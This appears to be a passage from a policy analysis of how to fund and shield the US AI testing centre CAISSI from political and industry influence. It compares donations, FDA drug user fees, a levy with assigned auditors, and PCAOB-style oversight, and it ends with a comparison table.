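In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Within six weeks the Pentagon's chief information officer had replaced Cairncross as White House cyber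 director, according to DiMolfetta's *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (2026).

### What outsiders can find out

CAISSI takes part in a voluntary framework under which the government reviews advanced models before release. The administration says it finished the framework on 1 August but has described it only in general terms. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of power in the presidency, asked for the text, the list of participants and the legal basis, and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Later that month the two sides reached an agreement on producing records, but the government then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

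In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 60 pages of 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them, including the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential advice. No court appears to have ruled on these claims.

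Foundations are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so in theory a public body is easier to check. In this case, the government released no documents under the Act, but it did provide an index of what it was withholding, and a judge can decide the case. A NIST foundation would not have to provide such an index or defend such a case.

### Whether being close to the White House helps

Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry, according to ABC News. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

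Some evidence supports the second view. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre seems to have tested a model days beforehand, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute is close to ministers and seems to benefit from it. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published lists of vulnerabilities that the British institute found in their models, and the same documents credit none to CAISSI. But the institute also has far more money than CAISSI and over three times the staff, so its closeness to ministers may explain only a little of the difference.

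The record shows that the White House could remove the centre's director, stop its publications and take over the management of its staff without changing its budget. No published evidence shows that the White House changed a test result, and it is unclear whether officials stopped the reports to please developers. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre the week before, and later urged policymakers to give it more money.

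Congress can use the budget to steer research, and its treatment of gun research is as clear a case of agenda bias as any in the donors' record. In 1996 it took $2.6 million from CDC's injury centre, the amount the centre had spent on gun research the year before, and directed the money to brain injuries. It also barred CDC from using injury prevention funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The wording did not forbid research on guns, but CDC largely stopped funding it, and Congress provided no new money specifically for the subject until late 2019.

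The usual checks on public money would not have caught either problem. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* requires inspectors general to review grants and contracts, and agencies to report cost overruns above 10 per cent. These rules are good at finding wasted money but do not cover a finished report that nobody releases.

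Permanent legislation might help more. Transformer, whose main funder is the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, argues that writing CAISSI's duties into law would partly protect it from politics. A law could also set a deadline for publishing test results, with a narrow exception for dangerous details. Without such a duty, even a centre with a much larger budget could leave its results unpublished.

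Donated money has one advantage here, which is that an order to CAISSI to stop publishing would not bind outside evaluators paid directly by a NIST foundation. The advantage would be smaller if the foundation gave its money to CAISSI instead. The foundation would also not start out fully independent, because NIST's director would choose its first board, and in late 2026 the director was also running CAISSI.

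### Drug companies' fees at the FDA

Companies have paid for much of the FDA's reviewing since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Before then, the agency had too few reviewers, and companies and patients were tired of waiting. A company now pays a fee when it applies to sell a new drug and a yearly fee for drugs already approved. The application fee is about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 if the application includes clinical data. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs, so the agency depends on company money far more than the Reagan-Udall Foundation does.

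A single drug company gets little leverage over the FDA by paying its application fee. The FDA calculates the rate from a formula in the law, and applicants of the same kind owe the same amount, apart from waivers for some small firms and exemptions for rare-disease drugs. The company can't earmark the fee for a friendly reviewer or get it back if the FDA rejects the drug, and it can avoid paying only by giving up the application. A donor to a foundation, by contrast, can wait to see how the last test turned out before giving again.

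The fee law also prevents company money from entirely replacing public funding, which is a risk with donations. The FDA can keep the fees only if Congress appropriates at least a minimum amount that rises with inflation. The NIST foundation bill has no such rule.

The industry as a group has much more influence. The law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with companies over what it will do with the money. It consults patients' and consumers' groups separately. The result is a set of performance goals, mostly deadlines. The FDA aims to decide on 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority ones within six. For most new drugs, these periods start 60 days after the company applies.

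For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. Congress relaxed the restriction in 2002 and lifted most of it in 2007. Until then, companies paid for quicker decisions, and this monitoring had to compete for scarce public money. A fee set by law can distort an agency's priorities even if no company can influence a decision about its own drug.

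### Whether deadlines made drugs less safe

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal of drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. If 2 in 100 drugs approved at other times were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean about 10 in 100. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

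In reply, FDA staff disputed the link and said the data contained errors. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Reviewers may have rushed these decisions. They may also have taken longest over the most doubtful drugs, in which case those drugs would have had more safety problems under any timetable.

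Comparisons of the years before and after 1992 show smaller differences. The Government Accountability Office calculated in 2002 that 3.1 per cent of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees later left the market for safety reasons, against 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after. Frank and colleagues (2014), in *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals*, followed drugs for up to 16 years. They estimated that 27 in 100 drugs approved after the law received a new black box warning or left the market, compared with 21 in 100 before it. This increase may only mean that the FDA became better at detecting harm or more willing to warn about it.

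Faster reviews also helped patients. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even if all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn is blamed on the law, the estimated loss was about 56,000 years. On those figures the fees were worth having, and nobody has shown that companies used them to buy approvals. The dispute is about the deadlines, which Congress could have changed while keeping the fees.

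Deadlines would be a bigger problem in AI testing, because every week of delay loses a developer sales and some of its lead over rivals. The June executive order envisages developers giving the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. If a fee came with a promise to finish in that time, evaluators would have reason to prefer quick tests, such as counting how many cyberattack tasks a model completes, over slower work on whether it hides its behaviour.

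A fee would also need a law that makes developers submit their models. If five developers each released four models a year and paid $1 million per model, the fee would raise $20 million, the amount the House committee's bill would authorise for CAISSI. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that disliked the last report could withhold its models and cut CAISSI's income by $4 million. A voluntary fee would give the developer much the same leverage as a donor has.

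### A levy, with someone else choosing the auditor

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal intermediary between developers and private AI auditors. They object that safety claims about AI still come from the companies or from testers the companies select. The clearinghouse would accredit audit firms against minimum standards and oversee them. It would collect fees from developers who opt in, use the money to support a market of auditors that new firms could enter, and assign an auditor to each audit.

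The plan would therefore separate paying for an audit from choosing the auditor. The Gujarat pollution trial is the best evidence that this can work, although it combined central assignment with surprise checks and a regulator with real power.

Because the fee is opt-in, a developer can presumably leave as well as decline to join, so the clearinghouse might hesitate to assign a strict auditor to its largest payer. A compulsory levy on all large developers, perhaps in proportion to revenue, would remove that threat. It would be politically difficult, though, because Congress would have to impose a charge on powerful companies that already object to much lighter rules.

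Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent, citing two Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. But their clearinghouse would also be federal, and a White House that can stop CAISSI's reports might pressure it to drop an auditor's accreditation. Spreading the work among several private firms would therefore reduce the risk of political interference but not eliminate it.

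Assigning auditors neutrally does not settle who decides what they look for. If the minimum standards cover cyberattacks but not deception, even an independent auditor will report on cyberattacks and not deception. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes an administration plan under which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. Of these options, this one would give developers the most control.

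### How the United States oversees company auditors

The most relevant American precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. The board sets auditing standards, fines firms that break them, and inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a levy based mainly on their size. The levy is compulsory, so a company that dislikes an inspection cannot respond by cutting the board's income.

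But the levy pays only for the overseer. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, through a committee of independent directors. The law limits what else the auditor can sell to the client and makes the partner in charge hand over after five years, but the firm can stay for decades. In 2011 the board considered making companies change audit firms regularly. Business groups and auditors objected, the House voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the board dropped the idea. Taking the choice of auditor away from AI developers altogether would probably meet at least as much resistance.

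Oversight seems to improve audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that have refused to let the board inspect auditors. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that block inspections may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Even with oversight, auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits inspected in 2023, although inspectors deliberately look at riskier audits.

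The levy that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has not kept it free of political influence. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its budget. The commission removed the board's chair in 2021, and in 2025 the commission's chair asked the next board chair to resign.

Illinois has gone further than any other state towards compulsory AI audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law signed in July will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Developers will presumably choose and pay their auditors, as listed companies do. They will not be able to refuse an audit, but they can still look for a lenient auditor. And if the audit checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the developer will also have set the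 standard it is audited against.

The Great American AI Act, a congressional draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, falls between the Illinois law and the clearinghouse plan. It would have CAISSI license private auditors and require frontier developers to have one. Developers would not have to follow the auditor's advice, according to Transformer, and the draft had little chance of passing before the end of 2026.

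The table compares the four ways of paying. The levy column is based on a compulsory charge with central assignment, which no country appears to have tried for AI.

| | Donation | Fee | Levy | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can withdraw the money? | Any donor, before paying or by not giving again | Congress; a company only by giving up the service | Congress; no single company | Congress, every year |
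| Who picks the question? | The donor, if the gift is restricted; otherwise the foundation or agency | The regulator, within goals it negotiates with industry | Whoever writes the audit standards | The agency, under pressure from Congress and the White House |
| Who picks the tester? | The foundation or agency, or the donor if the rules allow it | The regulator, which mostly uses its own staff | The central body | The agency |
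| What evidence exists? | Disputed gifts at the health foundations; comparisons of drug trials, mostly with direct company funding | Conflicting studies of FDA deadlines; no proof that companies bought approvals | The Gujarat trial for central assignment; Lamoreaux's comparison for oversight | CAISSI in 2026 and CDC's gun research, both single cases |
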